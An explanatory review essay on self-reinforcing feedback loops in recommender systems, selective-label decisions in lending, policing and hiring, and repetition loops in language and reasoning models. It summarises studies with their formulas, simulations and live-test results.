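A modern recommender fits a model to each person's past behaviour and refits it as new data arrive. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this with 100 users whose tastes never change, which isolates the first loop. Ten new items arrive at each step, and each user picks one, guided by the system's ranking and by an imperfect sense of what they will like. Chaney and colleagues measured how much similar users' choices overlapped and compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true preferences.

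When each recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With retraining at every step, it kept rising for every method except random recommendation, with no matching gain in how much users liked their items. Users who benefited less from the system also tended to make choices more like those of their nearest neighbour. Random recommendation avoids the rise in overlap only by ignoring what people like. A more practical option may be to weight the logged choices in training to correct for what the system had shown. In a preliminary test, this both made users better off and reduced the overlap.

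Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, found that recommendations narrowed in a simulation that started from real film ratings. Their measure of diversity, the average distance between films in a space of descriptive tags, dropped from 6.75 to 6.30 after ten rounds of retraining. This is close to a worst case, because the simulated users watched everything the system recommended and rated it exactly as the system predicted, so no rating contradicted its predictions. They also tested whether one user could escape the narrowing by giving high ratings to random films and found no significant improvement, so random input from one person has little effect if the system keeps choosing as before.

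### When tastes shift too

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, added the second loop. Working at Google DeepMind, they treated a user's interests as a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities with a rule for how they change from one step to the next. The user's interest in item a at step t is a number μ_t(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. The system shows some items, the user clicks on some of them, and the interests change in response. The distance from the original interests is

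‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = square root of the sum, over all items a, of (μ_t(a) − μ_0(a))²

Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any given bound, even if it later shrinks again, and strongly degenerate if it eventually stays above any given bound.

Jiang and colleagues prove conditions for both weak and strong degeneracy of a user's interest in an item that is recommended repeatedly. Weak degeneracy requires a level of interest above which a further rise is always possible and below which a further fall is always possible. Even an interest that tends to return to its starting point can meet this condition, because a long enough run of chance moves in one direction will eventually carry it past any bound. Strong degeneracy also requires that steps be limited in size, and that interest rise on average by at least some fixed amount per step once it is high enough and fall by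 at least that much once it is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability one, which in practice means that the user ends up clicking on the item almost every time or almost never.

In the main simulation, the system shows the user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + exp(−μ)), where μ is the user's current interest in it. A click on item a adds δ(a) to μ, and not clicking subtracts the same amount. The initial interests lie between −1 and 1, and each item has its own δ between −0.01 and 0.01.

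If δ is positive, a click increases the user's interest, which makes another click more likely. A user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so the interest tends to rise, while an interest that starts at −1 tends to fall. If δ is negative, a click reduces the interest, as when someone tires of a song, and the interest tends to return to zero. Under the rule Jiang and colleagues use, interest goes to infinity only for items with a positive δ, although they state that it does so for every item.

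They compared five recommenders, averaging over 30 runs, and measured speed as the distance divided by the number of steps. In a further experiment, described below, they let the pool of items grow.

| Recommender | How it picks its five items | Speed of degeneration | Slowest tested pool growth that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Highest δ | Fastest | None |
| Oracle | Highest true interest | Second | None |
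| Thompson sampling | Highest random draw from its beliefs | Third | Linear |
| Upper confidence bound | Items never shown first, then highest average plus bonus | Fourth | Square root of time |
| Random | Every item equally likely | Slowest | Square root of time |

With every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Thompson sampling and UCB can recover from an unlucky start in a bandit, but this doesn't help much here. The user does now click most on the items these algorithms settle on, partly because the system has shown them so often.

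Even uniformly random recommendation leads to degeneration, though slowly. Each item appears on about 250 of the 5,000 pages, so the user's interest in it can move by at most 2.5, compared with 50 for an item that appears on every page. Random recommendation removes the first loop because the recommender doesn't learn from clicks, but the second continues because the user still reacts to every item shown.

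### How noise can speed up the loop

Jiang and colleagues also added random noise, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, to the oracle's scores and ran the simulation for up to 20,000 steps. Interests degenerated faster with a little noise than with none, and the degeneration slowed only as the noise increased further.

Noise can speed up the narrowing because the noiseless oracle sticks with items the user happened to like at the start, which are not necessarily the ones that build interest fastest. By a rough calculation from the paper's formulas, the noiseless oracle moves interests at about 60% of the optimal oracle's speed. Noise occasionally brings up other items. If one of them has a high δ, interest in it builds quickly, and the oracle starts to choose it regularly. As in a bandit problem, exploration helps find the option with the highest reward, which here is the item that builds interest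 fastest.

A fixed amount of noise cannot stop the loop permanently either. Noise between −ε and ε can reverse the order of two items only while their scores are within 2ε of each other. Even at ε = 10, the largest value in the experiment, the noise has no effect once the leading items are 20 points ahead of the rest. The softmax on counts fails for the same reason.

### A growing pool of items

If repeated exposure drives interests to extremes, the system can prevent this by limiting how often it shows each item. The pool of items must then grow at least linearly with time. For example, a recommender that shows five items per step makes 5t showings in t steps, so it needs at least t/20 items by step t to show none of them more than 100 times.

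The simulations seem to suggest a weaker requirement, but their 10,000 steps may be too few to reveal the problem. Jiang and colleagues started with 100 items and let the pool grow to 100 + 5t^η after t steps, with η set to 0, 0.5 or 1. Random recommendation and UCB stopped degenerating at η = 0.5, where the pool grows only as the square root of time, although UCB's curve still tilted slightly upwards. At that growth rate, a random recommender shows each original item about 130 times in the first 10,000 steps and 1,800 times in the first million, so interest in those items could still change a lot after the simulation ends. With linear growth, the corresponding numbers are about 6 and 11.

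Linear growth isn't sufficient, however. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate because they kept choosing the same items over new ones. A large fixed pool can even speed up degeneration when the recommender is accurate. It slowed degeneration under Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice, which had more items to try, but sped it up under both oracles, since a larger pool is likely to contain items that draw users in more strongly. A platform that predicts its users' interests well therefore can't rely on catalogue size and needs a rule that limits repetition.

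These results depend on how people react to repeated exposure, which Jiang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They acknowledge that interests are hidden and that their model treats users and items as independent of each other. Real tastes can also fade for reasons unrelated to the recommender. The simulation gives good reason to think exploration can backfire, but it can't show how often this happens on real platforms.

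### Live tests of exploration

Companies that run recommenders can measure clicks, viewing time and return visits, but not interest itself. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports live tests on a platform with billions of users. The recommender uses a softmax to assign probabilities to about 10 million items. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of choices that earned a reward, in this case a sign that the user enjoyed the item. Even the unmodified version took the top-scoring items and drew the rest of its candidates at random from the softmax.

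Chen and colleagues tried two main ways to make the recommender explore more. One was an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for spreading its probability across many items. The other multiplied the reward by four when a user enjoyed an item from a topic they hadn't engaged with in the past week. The table shows accuracy, topic diversity and "serendipity" on held-out data, where serendipity is the share of recommendations that came from a new topic and that the user enjoyed. The last column shows the effect on enjoyment in the live test.

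| Version | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Serendipity | Enjoyment in live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | (baseline) |
| Weak entropy bonus (0.1) | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 | No significant gain |
| Strong entropy bonus (0.5) | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | Slightly worse |
| Extra reward for new interests | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Significantly better |

The strong entropy bonus and the extra reward made recommendations equally diverse, but only the extra reward improved enjoyment. An entropy bonus spreads probability over everything, including items the user has no reason to like. The extra reward was given only for new topics that the user turned out to enjoy. Over six weeks, users in the extra-reward group engaged with more topics per week than the control group, and the difference grew over time. This is the best live evidence here that exploration can widen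 what people watch instead of just slowing the narrowing, although six weeks is short compared with the years people spend on such platforms. The kind of novelty also mattered, since rewarding new content providers instead of new topics had no effect on enjoyment.

Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, measured the drawbacks and benefits of exploration separately in a four-week test on Facebook Watch, Meta's video service. In two of the four groups, exploratory videos made up about 6% of what users saw, and Thompson sampling picked which unfamiliar creators to try. One of these groups, and one of the other two, had a model that learned from the exploration data. The changes below are relative to the group with neither exploratory videos nor this model. A "strong creator connection" means that a user engaged with the same creator at least a set number of times within a set period.

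| Exploratory videos shown | Model learns from exploration | Engagement | Strong creator connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change | +3.50% |

Exploration reduced engagement when the system didn't learn from it. When it did learn, the loss was no longer detectable, and the gain in creator connections was far larger than the separate effects of exploration and learning combined.

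Whether this counts as less narrowing is less clear. Views became more evenly spread across subtopics on the platform as a whole, which benefits neglected topics. But a strong creator connection by definition means that a user keeps choosing the same creator. The user could have found a welcome new interest, or exploration could have found something new to hook them, as in the noisy oracle simulation.

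Ordinary live tests also miss part of the benefit of exploration, because both groups usually draw on the same catalogue. If exploration in one group uncovers a good new video, the recommender can then show it to the other group too, which shrinks the difference between them. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, note that such tests often find no effect on engagement, or even a negative one. They therefore designed experiments at Google to measure how exploration changes the catalogue, and connected the catalogue's growth to users' long-term experience. This bears on the growing pool because new uploads enlarge it usefully only if the recommender shows them often enough to learn who likes them, and a purely greedy system may never do so.

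### Language models that suggest new interests

Conventional exploration systems learn from a platform's own logs, so the loop also limits which new interests they can propose. A language model has other sources, so it may connect photography and dogs with wildlife documentaries even if the platform has never recommended them together. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) used Google's Gemini-Pro to generate a new interest from two of a user's past ones, and a conventional recommender then picked videos on that subject. In live tests, the recommendations were both newer to users and of better quality than those of the existing systems.

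The loop can return when engineers try to improve such a model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and YouTube describe this problem in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*. Their model had about a 40% chance of repeating its training examples, so training it on more of the platform's logs risked reinforcing existing patterns. Reinforcement learning on user feedback failed. After 5,000 steps, the share of answers in the correct format had dropped from over 99% to 2%, and the model kept suggesting words that had earned high rewards, such as "cat" and "toys".

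They solved this by splitting the task between two models. The first generates five times as many suggestions as the platform needs, at a high temperature. The second, which has learned from users' reactions to earlier suggestions, picks the best ones. Viewers responded well to videos more often than with the first model alone. The recommendations were slightly less novel, but still newer to users than those of any other system in the comparison. High temperature helps here because the second model discards poor suggestions before anyone sees them, whereas an entropy bonus like the one Chen and colleagues tested has no such filter.

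More recent versions also steer the system toward novelty. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) used a model that can process the videos themselves, and its system had the highest novelty gain of those compared in a live test of over 30 days. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a language model writes short descriptions of each user's known interests and of others worth exploring, and the system draws one of each at random for every request. Users explored significantly more new topics. The random draw adds some variety, but most of the benefit comes from the descriptions written for exploration, which give the system relevant new interests to draw from.

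### How strong are filter bubbles?

The value of slowing the narrowing depends on how strong it is, and the evidence on that conflicts. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening with eight regularly retrained recommenders. They varied the share of choices in which people follow a recommendation, from none to all. Each person's consumption became less diverse over time at every setting, which Barlacchi and colleagues attribute to the feedback loop. But this includes the setting where nobody followed recommendations, so the recommender can't be the only cause. When the simulated people choose for themselves, they draw 80% of their options from popular items and their own past favourites, which could narrow their choices by itself. With the Last.fm data, those who relied more on recommendations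 ended up with more varied listening.

Across the whole population, however, following recommendations generally concentrated purchases on fewer items in the Amazon data. A recommender called SpectralCF had the strongest effect, raising the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all items sell equally, from 0.71 with no recommendations to 0.95 when people followed them every time. This happened even though the simulated people drew at random from a list of 20 recommendations, in proportion to their scores, instead of always taking the top one. As in Pólya's urn, sampling in proportion to the system's scores doesn't make the shares more equal.

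Studies of real users also disagree. A review by Barlacchi and colleagues cites a large experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023) that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes, and work by Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) that found more exposure to extreme content through chains of recommendations. Jiang and colleagues cite Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), who found that people's own choices did more than Facebook's algorithm to create echo chambers. The strongest fears about filter bubbles look exaggerated, at least for politics over short periods, though such studies can't rule out a slow narrowing of tastes over many years. If people's own choices cause much of the narrowing, showing them random items will do little to change it. That may be why live systems have had more success recommending new interests that people are likely to enjoy.

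## What happens when a system sees outcomes only where it acts?

A recommender that tries an unfamiliar video risks little more than a viewer scrolling past it. Exploration is riskier when a system makes decisions about people, but without it the system may learn nothing about those it turns away. A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. A court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem selective labels in 2017. A label is the recorded outcome that a program learns from. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since 1983. Doctors learn for certain whether a patient has a disease only if they choose to test that patient.

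Like the greedy bandit learner, a lender can therefore correct predictions that are too high, but not ones so low that it rejects someone who would have repaid. Testing the model on past loans won't reveal these mistakes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate and fair a lending model is for all applicants.

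Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an extreme example. Every applicant would repay, but the lender's model favours a trait that only a tenth of them have, and the lender approves only that tenth. They all repay, so retraining on their data gives the trait as much weight as the model allows. Retraining on data from all applicants would have reduced that weight to zero, and everyone would have got a loan. Collecting more data doesn't help, because it all comes from the favoured tenth.

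### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing programs use crime records to decide where to send patrols. Some incidents are recorded because residents report them, but officers discover others on patrol, and only in the areas they visit. Ensign and colleagues model this process as an urn, with one officer and two areas, A and B. Each ball is a recorded incident, coloured by area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. The officer finds an incident there with a probability equal to the area's crime rate, λ_A or λ_B, and adds a ball of the same colour if that happens. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

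If the two crime rates are equal, this is Pólya's urn with some idle days, so the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the starting record. If the rates differ, let x be B's share of the balls. The next new ball belongs to B with probability

f(x) = λ_B x / [λ_B x + λ_A (1 − x)]

This urn function meets the diagonal only at 0 and 1. Its slope is λ_B/λ_A at 0 and λ_A/λ_B at 1, so if B has even slightly more crime, only sending every patrol to B is stable. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 52% of patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share goes to 100% with probability one.

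The end state described by that proof may take a very long time to reach. On the average path, B's count grows as A's count to the power λ_B/λ_A, or 1.1 in this example. If both areas start with equal records, A's record must grow about a thousandfold before B's is twice as large. The runaway is faster when crime rates differ more and old incidents drop out of the record. In a simulation with estimated drug-crime rates for two areas of Oakland, California, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 days, the allocation converged on sending every patrol to the area with more crime, although that area had only 56.7% of the crime.

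Residents' reports soften the effect because they come from both areas no matter where the officer goes. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the paper's equations put the busier Oakland area's long-run share at about 60%, close to the correct figure. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. In work on Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the actual crime rate (described in Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*).

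### Discarding some of what patrols find

The urn runs away because it counts incidents without taking into account how many patrols it took to find them. Ensign and colleagues repair it with one more random draw. When the officer finds an incident, they draw a second ball and record the incident only if this ball belongs to the other area. If 90% of the balls belong to A, an incident found in A has a 10% chance of entering the record, and one found in B has a 90% chance. With x now standing for A's share of the balls, the daily chances of a new ball are

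for A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)

for B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

Both expressions contain the factor x(1 − x), which cancels, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the urn holds. The urn function is now flat, and new balls steadily dilute any early lead. When the record also includes residents' reports, the repair filters only the incidents that patrols discovered.

In the original urn model, the officer already chose an area at random, and that didn't stop the runaway feedback. The repair keeps the rule for choosing an area and adds randomness to how the data are used. This added randomness is optional, because weighting each incident by one over the probability of a patrol in that area has the same effect on average. Survey statisticians have used such weights since 1952.

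Both versions require that every area has some chance of a patrol. If the police always go to the area with the highest prediction, they discover no incidents elsewhere, so there is nothing there to reweight. The repair is also slow when patrols are very uneven. With equal crime rates and 99% of patrols in one area, it discards about 98% of the incidents. It also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate. If they are more likely to record an offence in one area, the repaired urn will treat that bias as a difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may fail without this assumption.

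They also tested the repair on PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime makes others nearby more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. In 300 simulated year-long runs, the program retrained daily on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the repair, patrol shares varied wildly between runs and didn't settle at the correct value. With it, they still fluctuated a lot, but around that value. The test was favourable because the simulation sent officers to each area with a probability proportional to its predicted crime. In actual use, according to the same paper, officers go to the areas with the highest predictions.

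Semsar and colleagues used real crime records from Baltimore to test for feedback loops, running 20 simulations of 300 days of patrols in each of eight settings. They found loops in both PredPol and hot-spot policing, an older approach that maps where past crimes cluster. On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the most crime in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five. They warn that PredPol's bias grew faster and might later overtake that of hot-spot policing, but on one of their measures a hot-spot method's bias grew fastest in five settings. In some cases the extra patrols went to mostly White neighbourhoods, unlike in an earlier study of Oakland. Which neighbourhoods get the extra patrols therefore seems to depend on the city and its records.

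There is little evidence from real patrols. Semsar and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hotspots and days when analysts did. The trial did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated over long use of the algorithm, so it doesn't rule out a feedback loop that develops slowly.

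### Lending with a fixed cut-off

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, argue that a lender with a fixed cut-off can stay wrong however much data it collects. Suppose a repaid loan gains the lender 0.3 units and a default costs it 0.7. An applicant who repays with probability p is then worth p − 0.7 on average, so a lender that knew every p would approve everyone with p above 0.7. A real lender has to estimate p from the people it has already approved.

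One study simulated a new bank using data on American credit scores, which run from 300 to 820 in its example. The bank begins by lending only to people above some starting score, fits a model to their repayments, and then approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70%. Starting scores of 650 or more led to essentially useless decisions, because a model fitted only to safe borrowers predicted poorly for everyone else. Lower starting scores could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

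Repeated retraining may not fix this. Some learning methods change a model only when it makes mistakes on its training data. If a bank lends only to people who always repay, the model makes no mistakes on the resulting data, so such a method never lowers the cut-off. Kilbertus and colleagues' proof of failure applies to methods that never approve anyone they previously rejected. Other methods may extrapolate and lower the cut-off on their own, so a fixed rule does not always get stuck.

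Their solution gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The bank then weights each outcome by one over that chance, as in the weighted version of the police repair. A loan that had a 5% chance of approval counts 20 times, because it stands in for 19 similar applicants whom the bank rejected. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data from any such policy are enough to find the best policy. They also point out that the policy doesn't have to be random, since approving every tenth applicant, for instance, would work.

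One version, the semi-logistic policy, randomizes only below the cut-off. It approves everyone with a score s of zero or more, and anyone below zero with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)). That probability is almost 50% just below the cut-off, 12% at s = −2 and 2% at s = −4, so most of the exploration involves borderline applicants.

In simulations with invented data, fixed cut-offs got stuck even when the chance of repaying rose steadily with the score. In a harder case, where good applicants fell into two separate score bands, the fixed rules missed the lower band, while the randomized ones eventually found the best single cut-off. Kilbertus and colleagues also used records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, whom officials had assessed with the risk-scoring program COMPAS. The task was to decide whom to release while learning only from those released. Fixed cut-offs did slightly better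 at first, but after 100 of the 200 steps the randomized policies were ahead on total benefit, even including their losses from early exploration. The randomized policies also released White and other offenders at more similar rates. The experiment treats the records as fully accurate, although they probably suffer from selective labels too.

Valdrighi and colleagues try to avoid random approvals. They assume that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, so the outcomes of accepted applicants put upper and lower limits on the chances of rejected ones. The lender then trains its model for the worst case within those limits. Over 400 rounds of simulated lending, this lender performed nearly as well as one that sees every outcome. But the lender must know how quickly the chance of repaying can change between similar applicants, which it can't learn from accepted applicants alone.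 In one experiment, the researchers estimated this rate from a small group of randomly accepted applicants, which reintroduced some exploration.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained two screening programs on applications from 2016 and 2017, then replayed the applications from January 2018 to April 2019, updating the programs after every 100 applicants. One program picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other used an upper confidence bound, a bandit method. It added a bonus for applicants whose characteristics were unusual in its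 data, so its exploration was directed rather than random.

| Who picked the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Prediction only | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Prediction plus exploration bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Compared with the recruiters, the purely predictive program cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring program more than doubled it. The exploring program's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the predictive program's, but still far above the recruiters' 10%.

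The hiring rates for the programs are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the programs picked. Li and colleagues filled the gaps with the outcomes of similar applicants who were interviewed. This would make those rates too high if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data don't show. To check, they compared strict recruiters with lenient ones, since the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. The strict recruiters' picks did no better in interviews, which suggests that recruiters weren't noticing such weaknesses.

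The same lottery allowed a more direct test on borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among them, the company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring program and 6.3% of those with low scores. Higher scores should predict more hires, as they did here, but judging by the reported standard errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the predictive program would cut interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up 4.5% of borderline applicants with high scores from that program and 13.9% of those with low scores.

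The replay also limited what the programs could learn. If the exploring program picked 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed only five of them, the program got only five outcomes. Neither program visibly learned anything over the 16 months, so the table shows how an exploration bonus changes who is picked for an interview, not what a company would learn by using one. To study learning, Li and colleagues simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants. The exploring program detected the rise much sooner, because the predictive one picked so few Black applicants for interviews. When they simulated a fall in a minority group's quality instead, the exploring program sharply cut the number it picked from that group, which a fixed quota would not allow.

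This is good evidence that prediction alone can keep a group out and that exploration could let it in, but a live trial would be more convincing. The programs also learned whom the company hires, so any bias in its final decisions would remain. Li and colleagues found no reports of companies using bandit methods for hiring.

### Who bears the risk of exploration?

An exploratory interview takes a few hours of staff time, and the applicant usually benefits. A random loan can leave someone with a debt they can't repay, and a random release from jail can lead to a crime against a stranger. Unlike a patient asked to join a clinical trial, the victim of that crime had no chance to refuse. Most of the benefit from such random decisions goes to the institution and to later applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues describe releasing defendants by a coin flip as unethical, and call for a broader discussion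 of random decisions in criminal justice.

This objection is strong, but a fixed rule also imposes risks without consent on the people it wrongly rejects, and nobody finds out about those mistakes. The practical question is how to get the missing information with the least harm.

One answer is to approve only a small share of applicants at random. To estimate a repayment rate of about 70% to within five percentage points, a lender needs roughly 320 random approvals. If it randomly approves 1% of the people it would otherwise reject, it needs 32,000 such applicants to reach that number. A large bank could see that many, but a small lender, or any lender studying a rare group, could need many years.

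Exploring near the cut-off makes each trial cheaper. In the example above, a loan to someone with a 65% chance of repaying loses 0.05 units on average, while a loan to someone with a 20% chance loses 0.5. But borderline cases reveal little about a group that the model has wrongly scored far below the cut-off.

Audits work well where checking a case does little harm. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends picking claims at random, in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud. Proportional sampling failed in the police urn, but an insurer also records the investigations that find nothing, so it can learn the rate of fraud and not just a count. The paper's simulations suggest this works over time, but the paper offers no proof.

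Institutions can also use variation that already exists, as Li and colleagues did with strict and lenient recruiters. This exposes nobody to a new risk. But if a single program with a fixed cut-off replaced all the recruiters, that variation would disappear, and the company would have to create some on purpose.

Some decisions leave almost no room for exploration. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient whom they don't expect to recover, and then nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. Randomizing that decision to improve a prediction program would be very hard to defend. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses experts' judgements of what would have happened. Those experts may make the same mistakes as the treating doctors, but asking them puts no patient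 at risk.

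## Does a higher temperature get a language model out of a repetition loop?

A language model can enter a self-reinforcing loop within a single answer. It generates each token based on all the text so far, including its own earlier output, so a phrase that has appeared once may become more likely to appear again. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout, whereas they change in loops where a model trains on its own output.

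A higher temperature gets most models out of word-for-word repetition, though their answers often remain too long. It helps much less when a model keeps returning to the same ideas over many turns.

### How a sentence makes itself more likely

Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2020 with *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They showed that language models produce bland, repetitive text at low temperatures and under beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws each token at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%.

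Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the feedback directly. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles, then gave it texts in which one sentence occurred up to 100 times in a row. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the sentence's tokens had become more probable. Their probability kept rising with almost every further repetition until it levelled off. This happened even with sentences made of random words, but the rise was faster for sentences with a higher initial probability. Only about 0.02% of the Wikipedia text consists of back-to-back repeated sentences, so the model can't simply be imitating its training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that it has learned the shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words last time.

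Greedy decoding is the worst policy here because it writes high-probability sentences, which reinforce themselves most strongly, and never takes a less likely token that would lead out of the loop. Sampling helps with both problems, but how much depends on how far the loop has gone. Suppose the model can either continue the repeated sentence or pick one other token. The table shows the average number of tokens it writes, up to and including the first one that leaves the loop.

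| Temperature | Repetition has 90% probability at T = 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | never | never | never |
| 0.5 | 82 | 9,800 | 100 million |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 22 | 465 |

A moderate temperature quickly ends a loop that has just started, but the answer may finish before it ends one that has repeated many times. Even after the model leaves a loop, the repeated sentences are still in the text and can lead it back in.

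In the urn with a softmax on counts, the leader's advantage grows without limit, so the urn locks at any temperature. The levelling-off that Xu and colleagues found suggests that a language model's scores stop growing at some point. If so, any temperature above zero leaves a fixed chance of leaving the loop at every token, and the model will eventually escape, though perhaps too late to be useful.

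Training can also weaken the feedback itself. Xu and colleagues trained their model on artificially repetitive text, with a penalty that taught it to halve a sentence's probability each time the sentence repeated. Afterward, the model repeated itself much less and predicted ordinary text just as well.

### Reasoning models that go in circles

Looping became less of a problem as models and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. These chains are full of restatements and fresh starts, so a loop has many places to begin. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and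 counted an answer as looping if it contained the same string of 30 tokens at least 20 times. Several of the models were distilled, meaning a smaller "student" model had learned from text written by a larger "teacher".

| Model | Answers that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 37% |
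| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (OpenThinker3's teacher) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |

Every model looped less often as the temperature rose, and looping largely disappeared at the higher settings. But the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

The student loops more than its teacher, but a student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop just as rarely. Pipis and colleagues therefore conclude that much of the looping comes from errors in what the student learned. Hard problems also cause more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning, which looped more on easy problems. It often found the answer and then got stuck announcing it, with lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

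### Two ways that learning errors cause loops

The first mechanism is a kind of risk aversion. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 1 − p and restates something it already knows with probability p. The right step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of n possible steps it is. The restatement is the same every time, so it is easy to learn. Training rewards the student for matching how often each action occurs. Each of the n steps is the right one in 1/n of the problems, so the student's best probabilities are

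p for the restatement, and (1 − p)/n for each possible step

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student assigns 30% to restating and splits the 70% for progress into five shares of 14%. Restating is therefore the student's most likely action, even though the teacher's is to move forward. A greedy student restates, ends up in the same position, and restates again.

Pipis and colleagues built this situation into a maze, where a path leads from the start to a fork with five branches, only one of which ends at the goal. They trained a small language model on walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard decision is which branch to take. If the model's probabilities at the fork exactly match the formula, it jumps back every time at temperature 0, on 90% of visits at T = 0.2, on 48% at T = 0.5 and on 30% at T = 1. But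 a higher temperature can't favour the right branch over the others, because all five have equal scores and a softmax always gives equal scores equal probabilities. The right branch gets 14% at T = 1 and stays below one in six however high the temperature goes.

The trained model behaved much like this. Under greedy choice it shuttled between start and fork, and reached the goal only 5% of the time. Raising the temperature only brought it to about 20%, the same as guessing, because the training walks always stayed on one branch and the model tended to retry the same branch after each return. Pipis and colleagues then trained a model on walks that sometimes tried wrong branches. Its accuracy rose from near zero at temperature 0 to 72% at T = 1, where its walks averaged 67 steps. A perfect learner would have needed 25 and reached the goal almost every time. On an easier maze with shorter branches,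 where the model could learn the right turn, it hardly looped at any temperature. (Pipis and colleagues retrained these small models after a reader found a bug, and the figures here are the corrected ones.)

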